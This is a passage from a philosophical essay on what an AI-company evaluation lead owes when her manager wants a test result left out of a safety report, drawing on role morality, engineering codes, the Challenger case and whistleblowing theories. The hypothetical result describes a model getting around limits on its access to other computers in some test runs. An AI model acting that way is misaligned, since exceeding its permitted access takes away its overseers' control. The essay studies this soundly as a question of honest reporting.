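A voluntarist would answer that anyone ought to get help for a sick prisoner. Taylor agrees that there may be a general duty to help, but she thinks the guard's role determines what he has to do. If he had been the camp's cook, he might have had to help in some other way.

Moreau excludes any obligation that is inconsistent with respecting everyone's life as equally valuable, including the life of the person who has the obligation, but she doesn't require the institution to be just. An officer who realises she is fighting an unjust war should perhaps stop, but she can't throw down her weapons and walk off. She has to lead her soldiers to safety and explain her decision to them. Moreau isn't sure how to draw the line between demanding obligations and ones that fail to respect the person who bears them.

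According to these replies, the commandant has no obligation to do his job well, but they rely on moral standards that don't come from his role. A sceptic might conclude that such standards alone determine a person's duties in a role. I doubt many courts would accept this about contracts.

General moral standards can rule out the commandant's duties without determining what a nurse owes her patients. Similarly, a court will refuse to enforce an agreement to commit a crime, but its grounds for refusing don't determine what the parties to a lawful contract owe each other. The objection does show that a role's purpose can create obligations only if people may decently serve that purpose.

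In a less extreme case, a tobacco company sets up a research department whose real purpose is to make smoking look safe. A scientist there has no duty to be good at misleading smokers. Similarly, if an AI company used its safety reports mainly to reassure customers, an evaluator who discovered this would have no duty to reassure them. She would have to serve the purpose the company claims for the reports or give up the work.

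Someone who thinks nobody should build advanced AI might regard every job in these companies as a wicked role. Taylor's approach would still leave an evaluator with some duties, just as it leaves the guard with a duty to call the medic, because people who read a safety report need it to be truthful whether or not the company should exist.

### Who decides what a role is for

People in an AI company can disagree in good faith about the purpose of a safety report. A manager may think it exists to meet the company's published commitments, while an evaluator may think it exists to warn people. A member of the public may take it for an independent check on the company. If each person can choose the purpose, each will end up with the duties they already wanted.

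Philosophers disagree about the purposes of much older roles. Leslie Green argues in *Law and the Role of a Judge* (2016) that judges have obligations to apply, improve and protect the law, while Michael Moore holds that a judge acting as a judge must only apply it. Taylor doubts that a role must have a single purpose. She points out that in many societies the role of a spouse, for example, is valuable in some ways and objectionable in others.

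One reply is that the employer decides what a role is for, because it created the job and pays for it. An employer can certainly stop publishing safety reports or turn an evaluator's job into a different one. It is less clear that an employer can describe a role one way to the public and privately use it for something else. If a café labels its cakes nut-free, the owner can't tell the baker that the labels are only there to attract customers.

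Taylor's account of social conventions suggests a better reply, although she doesn't use it for this purpose. She argues that people can't keep a convention going unless they can tell when others are following it. The norms of a role therefore can't normally depend on facts that the people involved can't easily know, such as a manager's private wish to avoid bad publicity or an evaluator's private sense of mission. But everyone can check what the company has told the public about its reports, and most people have a rough idea of what a test report is. On that evidence, a safety report should not leave readers with a false belief about the risks it covers, whatever else it is for.

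That is enough to rule out some instructions, but it leaves many questions open. Taylor also argues that conventions can't cover very unusual situations, because people haven't met them often enough to develop a response. AI evaluation is new, and few people have settled expectations about what an evaluator should do with a failure she saw once in a thousand runs, or when she may discuss results with outsiders. A professional code could fill some of these gaps. In the meantime, people will keep disagreeing, as they did in a 2026 dispute over contact with outside evaluators. Where the purpose of a role really leaves a question open, an employee has good reason to accept her manager's decision, for the reasons Collins gives for usually following instructions.

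### What the evaluation lead owes

The evaluation lead's role obliges her to press for including the result in the report, because the report would otherwise mislead the people it is meant to inform. She doesn't have to insist on her own wording. A short description of the test, including how artificial it was, would address her manager's stated worry and still inform readers. Even a note that the company had withheld some results about the model's limits would keep the report from misleading them.

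If her manager refuses, she should go to his superiors and then to the board. A voluntarist would agree, but would say that she has kept her promise to the company once the directors have heard the result, even if they leave it out. On the purpose view, her duty doesn't end with the directors' decision, because the report will mislead its readers whoever approved it. Like the company that wants a smaller audit, the directors can change the job, for example by publishing a product description that makes no claim to cover the model's risks. But as long as they publish a safety report, she can't properly be the person responsible for its tests while it leaves out what they found. She should refuse to sign, and resign if the company expects her to produce more reports like it.

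It is harder to say whether the evaluation lead also owes the result to the public, because a duty can exist for one person's sake but be owed to someone else. In an example Cruft takes from Joseph Raz, the British state pays child benefit for the good of children but owes the money to their parents. The evaluation lead's duty to be frank may likewise exist for the sake of readers, although she owes it to the company. Cruft thinks that a duty nobody created is owed to those whose good plays a major part in explaining it. But her duty depends heavily on a job that the company created, so it looks more like the duty to pay child benefit.

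Her role therefore gives her only a weak reason to go outside the company. The reason is stronger if a regulator supervises the company's safety reports, because the directors must then answer to the regulator too. Her role gives her the least reason to give the result to a journalist. The company asked her to test the model and left decisions about publication to others. Also, if evaluators often leaked results, companies might stop letting them see the worrying ones. If she has a duty to tell the press, it comes from how dangerous the model is and how few people know about the danger, so a colleague who happened to see the same result would have the same duty.

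## Duties that come from a profession

On the professional view, members of a profession owe the public some duties that no employer can waive. A hospital can't tell its doctors that patients' health is no longer their concern, because the standards of their profession apply wherever they work. An AI company, however, can change the purpose of an evaluator's job. If the people who test AI models also belong to a profession, its standards might answer questions that the purpose of their job leaves open.

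### What makes an occupation a profession

The philosopher Michael Davis, in *Profession and Professionalism*, defines a profession as a group of people in the same occupation who have voluntarily organised to earn their living by openly serving a moral ideal. They must serve it in morally permissible ways and go beyond what law, the market and ordinary morality already require.

Davis defines a moral ideal as a state of affairs that any rational person can recognise as good. Doctors, for example, have organised to cure the sick, and engineers to produce safe and useful objects. Chemists and chemical engineers can't form a single profession, because they train in different departments and generally do different work. Technical managers don't form a profession either, although many are well paid and highly educated, because they share no ideal and no standards for pursuing one.

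Davis doesn't think a profession needs a licence or a legal monopoly. AI developers could therefore form one without help from the state, and a law licensing them would not be enough to make them a profession.

### Why a professional code would bind anyone

Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992), in *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, reject the idea that engineers must follow their code because they promised to. They think an engineer who had never joined a society with a code would still have to behave as an engineer should.

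If engineers had no common standards, an employer would sometimes ask an engineer to approve something profitable that put other people at risk. She could refuse on personal grounds, but the employer could replace her with someone who would approve it, and might treat her conscience as a defect, like a tendency to make errors. If engineers in general put safety first, the employer gains little by replacing her, and she can object as an engineer, not just on personal grounds. Every engineer therefore has a reason to want the others to follow common standards.

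An engineer might benefit even more if everyone else followed the code and she made an exception for herself. Davis calls this cheating. To get work, she has to tell people she is an engineer, and they hire her partly because they expect her to do what engineers do. If she then does less, she takes unfair advantage of a practice that other engineers maintain. Cheating is wrong, so she has a pro tanto duty to follow the code.

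This is close to fair play, one of the four sources of obligation that Simmons accepts, so a voluntarist can agree with much of it. It also explains why an employer can't waive the duty. An engineer owes it to other engineers to keep to their shared standards, and her employer can't release her from a duty she owes to other people.

However, the argument seems to be wrong about who the victim is. If an engineer approves a dangerous bridge, the people who drive across it have a much stronger complaint than her fellow engineers. The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) once wrote, in a ruling that appears in TU Delft's *NSPE Verdict*, that an engineer who gives way on public safety gravely damages "the image and interests of all engineers". That is true, but endangering the public is a worse wrong. Davis could reply that the drivers already have a complaint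 under ordinary morality, and that her profession gives her a further duty to protect them.

Luegenbiehl and Davis also accept that a code binds only if people generally act on it, just as the rules of a game bind only when people are playing it.

### What the engineering and computing codes require

The first canon of the NSPE code requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, she must notify her employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". If she knows of an alleged violation of the code, she must report it to professional bodies and, when relevant, to public authorities. She must include all relevant information in her professional reports and avoid statements that omit a material fact. She must normally keep her employer's information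 confidential, but not where the law or the code requires disclosure. In one ethics opinion, NSPE advised that two engineers didn't need the consent of the organisation that had overruled them to go to the authorities.

Members of IEEE, an international society of electrical and electronics engineers, also agree to hold public safety paramount and "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main learned society for computing, adopted its current code in 2018. ACM says that when principles have to be weighed, "the public good is the paramount consideration". Under its code, computing professionals must also report signs of system risks that might result in harm, and may have to blow the whistle if leaders do not act.

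These societies have limited power over the people they address. NSPE expects its members to live up to its code. Luegenbiehl and Davis thought the code was at least potentially enforceable against licensed engineers, but most American engineers had no licence. They added that a society was unlikely to expel or even censure an engineer for breaking its code.

ACM (2018) addresses its code to all computing professionals, including students, but its enforcement procedure deals with complaints against members. The penalties can be serious for an academic. According to SIGCHI, ACM's group for research on how people use computers, they can include bans from ACM events, awards and leadership positions. Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, also mentions loss of membership for repeated violations. In 2020, the magazine reported, ACM and IEEE set up a joint committee, which hired professional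 investigators to look into complaints about a researcher's conduct around two conferences. But ACM can't stop anyone from building AI systems, and it can't expel developers who never joined.

A profession can also put a rule in its code because the rule suits its members. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade engineers to compete for work on price, until a US court ruled that this broke antitrust law and made the society withdraw the rule. The American Institute of Electrical Engineers' 1912 code made protecting a client's or employer's interests an engineer's first professional obligation, and its duties to the public were mostly about education. It also let engineers accept payments from suppliers if the client agreed, while the civil engineers' code forbade such payments. Byrne (2000), reviewing Davis's book *Thinking Like an Engineer*, thought that judging engineering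 by its codes was bound to give conflicting results.

According to Davis's *Engineering and ethics* (2021), most engineering codes now make public safety paramount, so the conflict over whom engineers should put first has largely gone. But the older rules show why it matters who writes a code. If AI companies wrote one for their own evaluators, it might closely resemble the code of 1912.

### Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger launch

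The standard example of professional judgement conflicting with a management decision is the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, unanimously recommended that NASA postpone the launch, due the next morning. They were worried about the O-rings, the seals between the segments of each booster. The temperature at the launch site would be close to freezing, and the worst O-ring damage on earlier flights had followed the coldest launch. The company had done almost no tests below 40°F (about 4°C).

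One of these engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned his managers the previous summer that a failed seal could kill the crew, and he argued against the launch that night.

NASA officials were unhappy with the evidence, but they would not launch without Thiokol's approval. Jerald Mason, a senior manager at Thiokol, looked at the data again and decided that the seals should hold. Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, still objected. According to *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics*, Mason told him to take off his "engineering hat" and put on his "management hat". Lund changed his mind. The shuttle exploded during its ascent and all seven astronauts died.

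Luegenbiehl and Davis think Lund should have told Mason that a company wanting a manager's judgement should not have hired an engineer. Lund's engineers had put safety first, as their code required, and could fairly expect him to support them.

Luegenbiehl and Davis argue that "the public" means people who are vulnerable to an engineer's decisions because they lack information, technical knowledge or time to think. By this definition, the code could cover the astronauts even though they worked for Thiokol's client. They knew about the ice on the boosters and could have refused to fly because of it, but they did not know about the danger from the O-rings, so they were members of the public for that risk. Lund could have refused to approve the launch, or insisted that someone explain the risk to the astronauts and let them decide.

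Boisjoly had less power than Lund because the launch didn't need his signature. In an account published by the Online Ethics Center, one of the engineers says that everyone who spoke out against the launch kept to the normal chain of command. He quotes a NASA colleague, Ben Powers, who said that once he had told his boss what he thought, the decision was up to the boss.

The current NSPE rule requires more than this, because an "appropriate" authority may be outside the chain of command. It is less clear whom Boisjoly should have called that night. NASA had already heard the engineers' evidence, and the astronauts most needed to hear it. He later testified to the official inquiry, and according to the engineer's account, those who testified suffered for it to varying degrees. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave Boisjoly a prize for what he did after the accident,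 according to the host of his MIT talk *Engineering Ethics*.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that over several years both engineers and managers came to accept damage to the seals as normal, disputing the usual story in which managers put the schedule ahead of safety. If she is right, telling engineers to put safety first would not have been enough, because they also needed a standard for how much damage was too much. Luegenbiehl and Davis similarly say that this use of O-rings was too new for any manual to cover. Evaluators of AI models also have no settled standard for how often a model may get around its limits before someone should stop a release.

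### Whether AI work is a profession

In "Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI" (2019), the technology ethicist Brent Mittelstadt gave several reasons to doubt that principles will work as well in AI development as in medicine. Doctors and patients share the aim of improving the patient's health, while AI developers have no such common aim and often work for companies whose interests differ from those of users. Doctors have also worked out over a long history what good practice means. A doctor who behaves badly can lose the right to practise, while AI developers face much weaker accountability.

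Under Davis's definition, weak accountability matters least, because a profession can exist without licences. The lack of a long history isn't decisive either. Electrical engineers had existed for decades when they adopted their 1912 code, and the code still put employers first. But Davis requires a common ideal, and AI developers don't clearly have one. Some want to cure diseases, some to build the most capable system they can, and others to sell advertising. They also come from different disciplines and do different work, so they may not even share an occupation.

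*Excuses, excuses* (2025) argues that the market treats AI developers as central to the business but hardly as moral agents, and that this is unjustifiable. One excuse developers may give, known as the problem of many hands, is that no one person is to blame for the harm a system does because hundreds of people worked on it. The article rejects such excuses and cites studies in which developers said they felt responsible for more than their role. It also finds that developers lack a strong community that could examine their choices.

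Tricia Griffin, who interviewed more than 40 senior AI developers for her doctoral thesis, describes the same gap in Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*. She says a developer asked to do something unethical can quit or blow the whistle, and that some pretend the request isn't technically feasible. At conferences, developers examine each other's models for technical faults but rarely discuss the ethics. Griffin wants better ethics teaching, workplaces where people can raise ethical questions, and a community of developers who help each other with them.

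These findings mostly support Mittelstadt's doubts. Developers can be morally responsible for what they build without belonging to a profession, just as a carpenter is responsible for a staircase. Davis's argument also requires a practice that developers maintain together and that one of them could cheat on. If they have no community to examine their choices, they probably don't have such a practice yet.

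*Excuses, excuses* draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who describes a practice as an activity that pursues goods internal to it, as chess players value a well-played game for its own sake. But *How Should the Concept of a Profession Be Understood* (2016) concludes that MacIntyre's idea isn't enough to explain what a profession is. Developers may value an elegant model for its own sake without having agreed on any duties to its users.

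Some people in AI companies may already belong to an older profession, software engineering. Davis wrote a book subtitled *How Software Engineering Became a Profession*, and ACM and IEEE-CS's *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* covers testing as well as design. Someone hired as a software engineer to test models can't easily say that these standards don't apply to her, though a colleague who came from physics or psychology could say so more plausibly.

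Evaluators may also be closer to forming their own profession than AI developers in general are. They do similar work to one another and could agree on an ideal, such as telling people accurately what a model can do. They would still need common standards, and most of them would have to keep to those standards when an employer objected.

### Whether reading a code changes what people do

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the ACM code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They asked everyone to imagine starting work as the lead developer at a company. They told about half of the participants, chosen at random, only that the company had strong ethical standards. They told the rest that its culture was based on the ACM code and showed them a short version with a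 link to the full text. Each participant then read 11 situations and, for each, chose one of two actions or answered that they were unsure.

The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any situation, among either students or professionals. They got the same result when they left out students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least thirty seconds on the page that described the company.

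One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed cars to cheat emissions tests. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics would have written the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who didn't see it. Since more than a third of those who didn't see the code would have cheated, it could have improved many answers. Students who recognised the Volkswagen story were less willing to cheat, and none of the 19 who mentioned it chose to. The researchers suggest that news stories may influence developers more than codes do, although students who follow such stories may have cared more about ethics to begin with.

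The study measured only what people said they would do after a brief look at a code, and a larger sample might have revealed a small effect. It adapted a 1998 experiment on business students, in which Cleek and Leonard also found no significant effect. But several studies in other fields have found that people make fewer unethical decisions when there is a code. Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018) that he still thought it admirable for ACM to maintain one.

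A code can bind people without changing what they do. If drivers who have just passed a speed limit sign go as fast as drivers who haven't, the sign doesn't work very well, but the limit still applies to all of them. Similarly, a man who promised to be home by six still has to be, even if reminding him makes no difference.

Davis has to take some account of how people behave, because he thinks a code binds only when people generally act on it. But McNamara and colleagues compared people who had read the code with people who hadn't. Luegenbiehl and Davis point out that engineers can follow a code without knowing that it exists, so reading it would also have made no difference if everyone in the experiment already behaved as it requires.

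The number of professionals who would have cheated the emissions test is a bigger problem for Davis. If about two in five developers would really do this, it is hard to say that they share a practice of putting the public first. One imaginary situation is weak evidence that they lack such a practice, though it fits with the finding that only 39 of the 105 professionals knew ACM had a code.

### What the evaluation lead owes

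If the NSPE rules applied to the evaluation lead, she would have to include the result or keep her name off the report. The rule about relevant information applies to every professional report, so she wouldn't need to show that the model was dangerous. Neither her manager nor the directors could release her from it. She could also tell her manager that no competent engineer would sign the report without the result, which is harder to dismiss than a personal objection.

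The rules could also require her to report outside the company. She would have to notify an appropriate authority if the decision to overrule her endangered life or property. A model that can get around limits on its access to other computers might endanger either, but she saw this behaviour in a small share of runs of an artificial test. If she judged the danger to be real and the company meant to release the model anyway, she would have to tell a regulator that could act. Even without such a danger, she might have to report her manager to a professional body if he is also an engineer, because telling her to omit a material fact looks like a violation of the code. Engineers must also notify the authorities when an employer insists on plans or specifications that fall short of engineering standards, but a safety report is not a plan or specification. NSPE's code refers to reports to authorities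 and professional bodies, which don't include journalists. The IEEE clause on prompt disclosure doesn't name a recipient, so it gives her a little more reason to warn the public directly.

Whether she has any of these duties depends on facts about her and her colleagues. If she joined ACM, she committed herself to its code, including the duty to report risks, and a voluntarist would say that she should keep her word. If she got the job by presenting herself as a software engineer, Davis's argument implies that she has a duty to meet software engineers' standards, provided that other software engineers generally do. If she is a physicist who belongs to no society, she has no professional duty yet, and her reasons to press for the result must come from elsewhere.

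Evaluators could change this themselves. If the people who lead evaluations at several companies announced that they would not sign a report that left out a result like hers, and kept their word, her manager would find it much harder to replace her with somebody who would sign. An evaluator who built her reputation on that announcement and then quietly signed such a report would be cheating those who kept their word.

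## Ordinary duties of people with special knowledge

An evaluator who belongs to no professional society still knows things about a model that the public doesn't. Some philosophers think that her knowledge, her abilities and what her work helps to cause explain most of her duties. Judith Andre put the idea in the title of a 1991 article, "Role Morality as a Complex Instance of Ordinary Morality". On this view, everyone has the same basic duties, such as not harming or deceiving others and warning them of danger, and a job changes only the facts to which those duties apply.

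A plumber who smells gas in a customer's kitchen should say so, and so should a dinner guest who recognises the smell. The plumber is more likely to recognise it and knows how to turn off the supply, and if he fitted the boiler he may have caused the leak. These facts explain why people would blame him more than the guest for keeping quiet, without any special morality for plumbers. *Ethics and the organizational person* (1991) makes a similar argument about engineers in large organisations, treating their responsibilities as the same as those of any other employee in the relevant situation.

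### How the view differs from consent and purpose

Voluntarists also believe in natural duties, so they can agree with much of this. Simmons used a natural duty to explain why even a conscripted army medic must help the wounded. But voluntarists think whatever is special about an employee's position comes from her agreement, while Andre thinks a promise is only one of the facts that matter.

Suppose the company accidentally emails the evaluation lead's test logs to an outside accountant who used to work in computer security. She has promised the company nothing about its tests, and warning people about AI models is not part of her role's purpose. If she understands the logs and can warn people as easily as the evaluation lead can, she has the same duty to warn them as the lead does. An evaluator who was on leave and never heard about the result has no duty to reveal it, whatever her contract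 says.

This seems to give evaluators a reason to run fewer tests, since they can't have a duty to report what they never found. But ordinary morality, like voluntarism, can say that people owe something to those they encourage to rely on them. If a man at the beach offers to watch a child, he can't excuse himself by saying he was reading and saw nothing. Similarly, an evaluator who has encouraged people to rely on her can't excuse herself by saying she never ran the test. In practice, this brings the view close to the one that derives duties from a role's purpose, because people learn what to rely on from what they hear about the role.

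Ordinary morality has more difficulty explaining why someone in a role may ignore things that would normally matter. Asked on a philosophy website whether role morality was just an excuse for lawyers, Thomas Pogge (2006) replied that people in some roles, such as trustees, are right to disregard considerations that would otherwise carry great weight. A trustee who manages an orphan's money shouldn't give it to a poorer child, but ordinary morality can explain that, because the money belongs to the orphan. The case of a defence lawyer who knows where a body is hidden is more difficult. Ordinary morality gives him a strong reason to keep the secret, because clients won't speak freely to lawyers who talk, but he still seems to have to weigh that reason against the family's grief every time. Someone who thinks he needn't even consider telling the family will want a theory in which the role itself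 can justify ignoring their grief.

### De George's conditions for going public

Richard De George, an American business ethicist, worked out what the natural duty to prevent serious harm might mean for employees while discussing the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes his rule of thumb. De George thought that engineers and other workers in large corporations may go public about the safety of a product if they meet three conditions:

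1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. The employee has told her superiors about her concern.
3. If her immediate superiors don't deal with it, she has tried every channel inside the company, including the board of directors.

He thought that she has an obligation to go public only if she also meets two more:

4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and the company's policy is wrong.
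5. There is strong evidence that making the information public will in fact prevent the harm.

Taken literally, De George would allow an employee to go public without any documents. *Corporate whistleblowing* (Novakovic, 2023) includes documented evidence among the conditions for permissible disclosure. That seems more sensible, because a disclosure can put colleagues out of work, and they could reasonably complain if it rested on a hunch.

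The evaluation lead doesn't currently meet even the conditions for permission, because it is unclear whether the model will do serious harm. The Hugging Face incident gives her worry some basis, but her result doesn't establish what this model will do once people use it.

She has heard her manager's reasons, and she has to make sure that he has heard hers. If he doesn't change his mind, she has to go to his superiors and then to the board. The report is due out next week, so she may not have time for every formal procedure, but she does have time to write to a director. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* gives a version of the conditions that requires her to use only as many internal procedures as are reasonable given the danger to others and her own safety.

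She repeated the test, and her records would convince an impartial observer that the model got around its limit. But they might not convince that observer that the company was wrong to leave the result out, particularly because nobody outside the company has the model to run the test again.

She would find it hardest to show that publicity would prevent harm. Customers might ignore a news story about an obscure test, and the company might release the model anyway. If a regulator has the power to delay the release, telling the regulator would be more likely to prevent harm. So if the directors refused to act and the likely harm was serious enough, De George would permit her to go public, but he probably wouldn't require it.

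### Davis's three paradoxes

Davis, the philosopher who defended engineers' codes, argues in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that this standard theory doesn't fit what people know about whistleblowers. He groups the exceptions into three paradoxes, and thinks there are so many that the theory doesn't seem to hold as a general rule.

The paradox of burden arises because whistleblowers often suffer badly for what they do. A duty to prevent harm usually requires only a modest sacrifice, as when a passer-by ruins his shoes to pull a child out of a pond. If whistleblowers had only that sort of duty, most of them would have gone far beyond it, yet many people think some of them did no more than they were obliged to do.

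The paradox of missing harm is that people sometimes blow the whistle when there is no harm left to prevent. Roger Boisjoly testified about the Challenger launch after the astronauts had died. According to ASME's *Inspiring Others to Ethical Action*, such testimony had implications for the design of later shuttles but mainly explained what had gone wrong. Davis thinks that calling a false official record of the accident a harm in itself would stretch the word "harm" until it meant little more than "wrong".

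The paradox of failure is that many whistleblowers prevent nothing. Chapman University's *The Whistle Blowers* (2013) describes how Cynthia Cooper and her staff uncovered a $3.8 billion accounting fraud at the telecoms company WorldCom in 2002, but Boisjoly's warnings failed to stop the launch. An employee can rarely know beforehand whether she will succeed, so if a duty to speak required strong evidence of success, she would almost never have one.

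A defender of De George could reply that his conditions describe only one of several ways to acquire a duty. Boisjoly might then have been obliged to testify for another reason, such as a duty to be honest with an official inquiry. But in the passage that Lee quotes, De George says that the two further conditions "have to be fulfilled", which sounds like a claim about every such duty. The reply would also make the theory of little use in some of the best-known cases.

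The paradox of missing harm may be the weakest of the three, since an honest account of one accident can help prevent the next. The paradox of failure is more serious, because it affects employees before they know how things will turn out.

### Complicity as a reason to disclose

Complicity is moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that others commit. Davis thinks that whistleblowers are usually deeply involved in the activity they reveal, and that their obligation comes "from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm" (quoted in *Whistleblowing*, Oxford University Press). Jing (2024) explains in *Speaking Truth to Power?* that, on this view, complicity is wrong in itself, whatever the consequences of the wrongdoing. An employee therefore discloses the wrong to stop being part of it, whereas Ceva and Bocchiola think she does so because people who hold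 office are accountable to one another.

On Davis's theory, an employee must reveal what she knows to the public, or to a suitable representative of the public, when six things are true:

1. What she would reveal comes from her work for an organisation.
2. She belongs to the organisation voluntarily.
3. She believes that the organisation, although legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing.
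4. She believes that her work will contribute more or less directly to the wrong if she keeps quiet.
5. She has good grounds for both beliefs.
6. Both beliefs are true.

None of these conditions mentions preventing harm or succeeding, so two of the paradoxes disappear. Davis answers the paradox of burden by arguing that people must bear greater burdens to avoid doing wrong than to do good. He tests the theory on Boisjoly's testimony. If Boisjoly's company was misleading the inquiry, his silence would have let it use his work on the seals to do so, even though the crew were already dead.

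The evaluation lead joined a legitimate company voluntarily and learned about the result through her work. Whether the company is about to do something seriously wrong depends on how much the missing result matters. If no reader would act on it, leaving it out is a small fault. But if a hospital is relying on the report to decide whether to connect the model to its computers, and the result would change that decision, the company is deceiving the hospital about a risk to its patients. That is a serious wrong even if nothing goes wrong at the hospital.

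Her work contributes directly to the deception, because she ran the tests and the report names her as responsible for them. Removing her name would reduce her contribution but not end it. The tests she did well would still help make the report convincing, and the company could keep using them after she resigned.

She repeated the test, so she has good grounds for believing that the model got around its limit. But if an undetected fault in the test software had produced both results, leaving them out would not have misled anyone about the model, and on Davis's theory she would have had no duty to reveal them. If she had already revealed them, nobody could fairly blame her for an honest mistake.

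Davis doesn't list internal complaints as a separate condition, but she should still go to the board first. If the directors put the result back in the report, there is no wrong left for her to contribute to.

If the directors refuse, Davis's theory requires her to tell a regulator or the public, even if she expects nobody to listen. Under De George's conditions, she has that duty only if she has strong evidence that speaking out will prevent harm.

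For some of her colleagues, the two theories give the opposite answers. Suppose a technician who looks after the company's network comes across the logs, understands them, and raises them with his superiors and the board without result. He has copies that would convince anyone, and he knows that publishing them would make the regulator stop a dangerous release. De George would say that he must publish them. Davis's theory gives him no duty to do so, unless keeping the network running counts as contributing to everything the company does. It would be very odd if he were allowed to let a disaster happen because he had nothing to do with the report. Preventing harm and keeping out of wrongdoing are both ordinary duties, and a person can have either one without the other, so neither theory can replace the other.

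### Dangers that are lawful and may never happen

Both theories fit ordinary industrial scandals better than they fit AI. If a company sells enough cars with badly placed fuel tanks, some passengers will be burned. An AI model may carry only a small chance of disaster, and releasing it may be legal.

De George's conditions refer to harm that a product will do, and Novakovic's version refers to a "serious and likely danger". Neither phrase covers a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe. The obvious change is to count a serious risk as a harm and measure it by the size and probability of the possible harm. By this measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 10,000 people is as bad as killing ten. The employee would then need strong evidence that publicity would reduce the risk, because she could never show that it would prevent a particular death.

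This change makes the conditions much easier to meet. Every large carmaker can predict that people will die in its cars, so thousands of its employees could claim that the risk entitled them to publish its confidential safety data. To exclude them, De George would have to compare each risk with the product's benefits and with the risks that people already accept. A single employee is often badly placed to make that comparison. She is also unlikely to find out later whether she was right, because if the model causes no disaster, her warning may have been unnecessary or may have made the company more careful.

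Davis's theory needs less revision because it concerns moral wrongdoing, and lawful conduct can be seriously wrong. A landlord who knows that a boiler sometimes leaks carbon monoxide wrongs his tenants by keeping it from them, even if no law makes him tell them and the boiler never leaks while they live there. Similarly, a company may do serious wrong by hiding a substantial risk from the people who will bear it. Oxford University Press mentions another justification that supports this view, namely that whistleblowing can increase people's autonomy, as a warning about the seals would have done for the Challenger astronauts.

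The drawback of this adaptation is that it locates the wrong in concealing the risk. If a company announces that its model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe and releases it anyway, its employees may still think the release is reckless, but they have nothing left to reveal. Publishing a risk also does little for people who never chose to use the model and can't avoid its effects. An employee who objects to the release itself has to ask whether to keep working on the model, which is a question about participation rather than disclosure.

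An employee can have a duty to disclose lawful but risky conduct, usually because the company has hidden the risk or described it falsely. The evaluation lead is in this position. She can object to a report that leaves out evidence about the model without first proving that releasing it would be wrong.

### When experts disagree about the danger

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) says that powerful AI could cause severe and perhaps irreversible harm without proper safeguards, but experts disagree about how likely this is. It also says that there is still no rigorous science of AI evaluation. An evaluator may therefore have excellent records of what a model did but no agreed way to work out how dangerous it is.

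Expert disagreement is a problem for De George's requirement of evidence that would convince an impartial observer. If the leading experts have seen the same evidence and disagree, an impartial observer may not be convinced either way. Employees would then have no duty to speak until the experts agreed, which might not happen until after an accident. De George could instead require only enough evidence to convince an impartial observer that somebody outside the company should examine the risk. Similarly, Bommasani and colleagues want governments to base policy on evidence from modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as well as from harms that have already happened.

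A lower standard of evidence will produce more false alarms. A company might lose customers over a faulty test, and after several false alarms the public might stop listening. The standard could therefore depend on who receives the information. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) distinguishes reports made inside an organisation, to supervisory authorities, and to the public through the media, and says that the last raise the most ethical questions. A puzzling result might justify a confidential report to a regulator with its own experts, while an employee would need much better evidence before calling a journalist.

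But a confidential report is useful only if the regulator acts on it. Bellaby (2018), in *The ethics of whistleblowing*, warns that when intelligence agencies extend their secrecy to their overseers, they merely create another layer of people whom nobody observes. A regulator that could neither publish what it learned nor delay a release would have the same weakness.

Davis's theory seems even harder to apply here, because it requires the employee's beliefs about the wrongdoing to be true as well as justified. If half the experts think a release is safe, she can hardly be sure that it is a serious wrong. But she doesn't have to settle that dispute if the wrong is concealment. Two doctors may disagree about whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour, but neither may hide the scan from the patient. Similarly, the evaluation lead and her manager can disagree about what the result means, but readers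 are still entitled to see it.

Jing argues more generally that theories based on conscience treat wrongdoing as a plain fact, even though power helps to determine what a society counts as true. Even without accepting that argument, we can accept that people in an AI company may absorb their employer's idea of an acceptable risk. The evaluation lead therefore has good reason to distrust her own sense of how dangerous the model is, which could be too high or too low, but much less reason to doubt what the model did in her test.

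Some omissions are reasonable. A company can't publish every possible sign of a problem, and readers of a 2,000-page report might miss the one result that mattered. Davis's theory still needs a way to tell important evidence from noise, and in a field without settled standards, the employee and her manager may also disagree about which evidence is important.

### Whether such duties demand too much

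Jeff Morris worked at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, where financial planners were knowingly giving harmful advice to elderly and vulnerable customers. Novakovic writes that Morris spent five years trying to get the bank and the financial regulator to put this right before he went to the media in 2013. His disclosures led to a national inquiry into the banks, and he later received the Order of Australia. But the bank fired him, his family left because of the financial strain, and he developed post-traumatic stress disorder.

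It seems harsh to say that anyone had a duty to go through this. Ethics Sage's *When should you blow the whistle* goes further, claiming that nobody has to take actions that might harm their own interests. That can't be right, because repaying a debt harms the interests of the debtor. A more moderate objection is that a moral theory for ordinary employees shouldn't expect them to be heroes. Jing mentions a similar worry, that these theories rely on extraordinary individuals. Some people at AI companies have a great deal to lose, as Daniel Kokotajlo did when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, and many of his colleagues may have had less to fall back on.

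TU Delft's version of De George's conditions requires a disclosure to prevent harm "at reasonable cost (all things considered)". If that cost includes the employee's own losses, a large enough loss cancels her duty to go public. This is harder to argue on Davis's theory, because there she goes public to avoid doing wrong herself.

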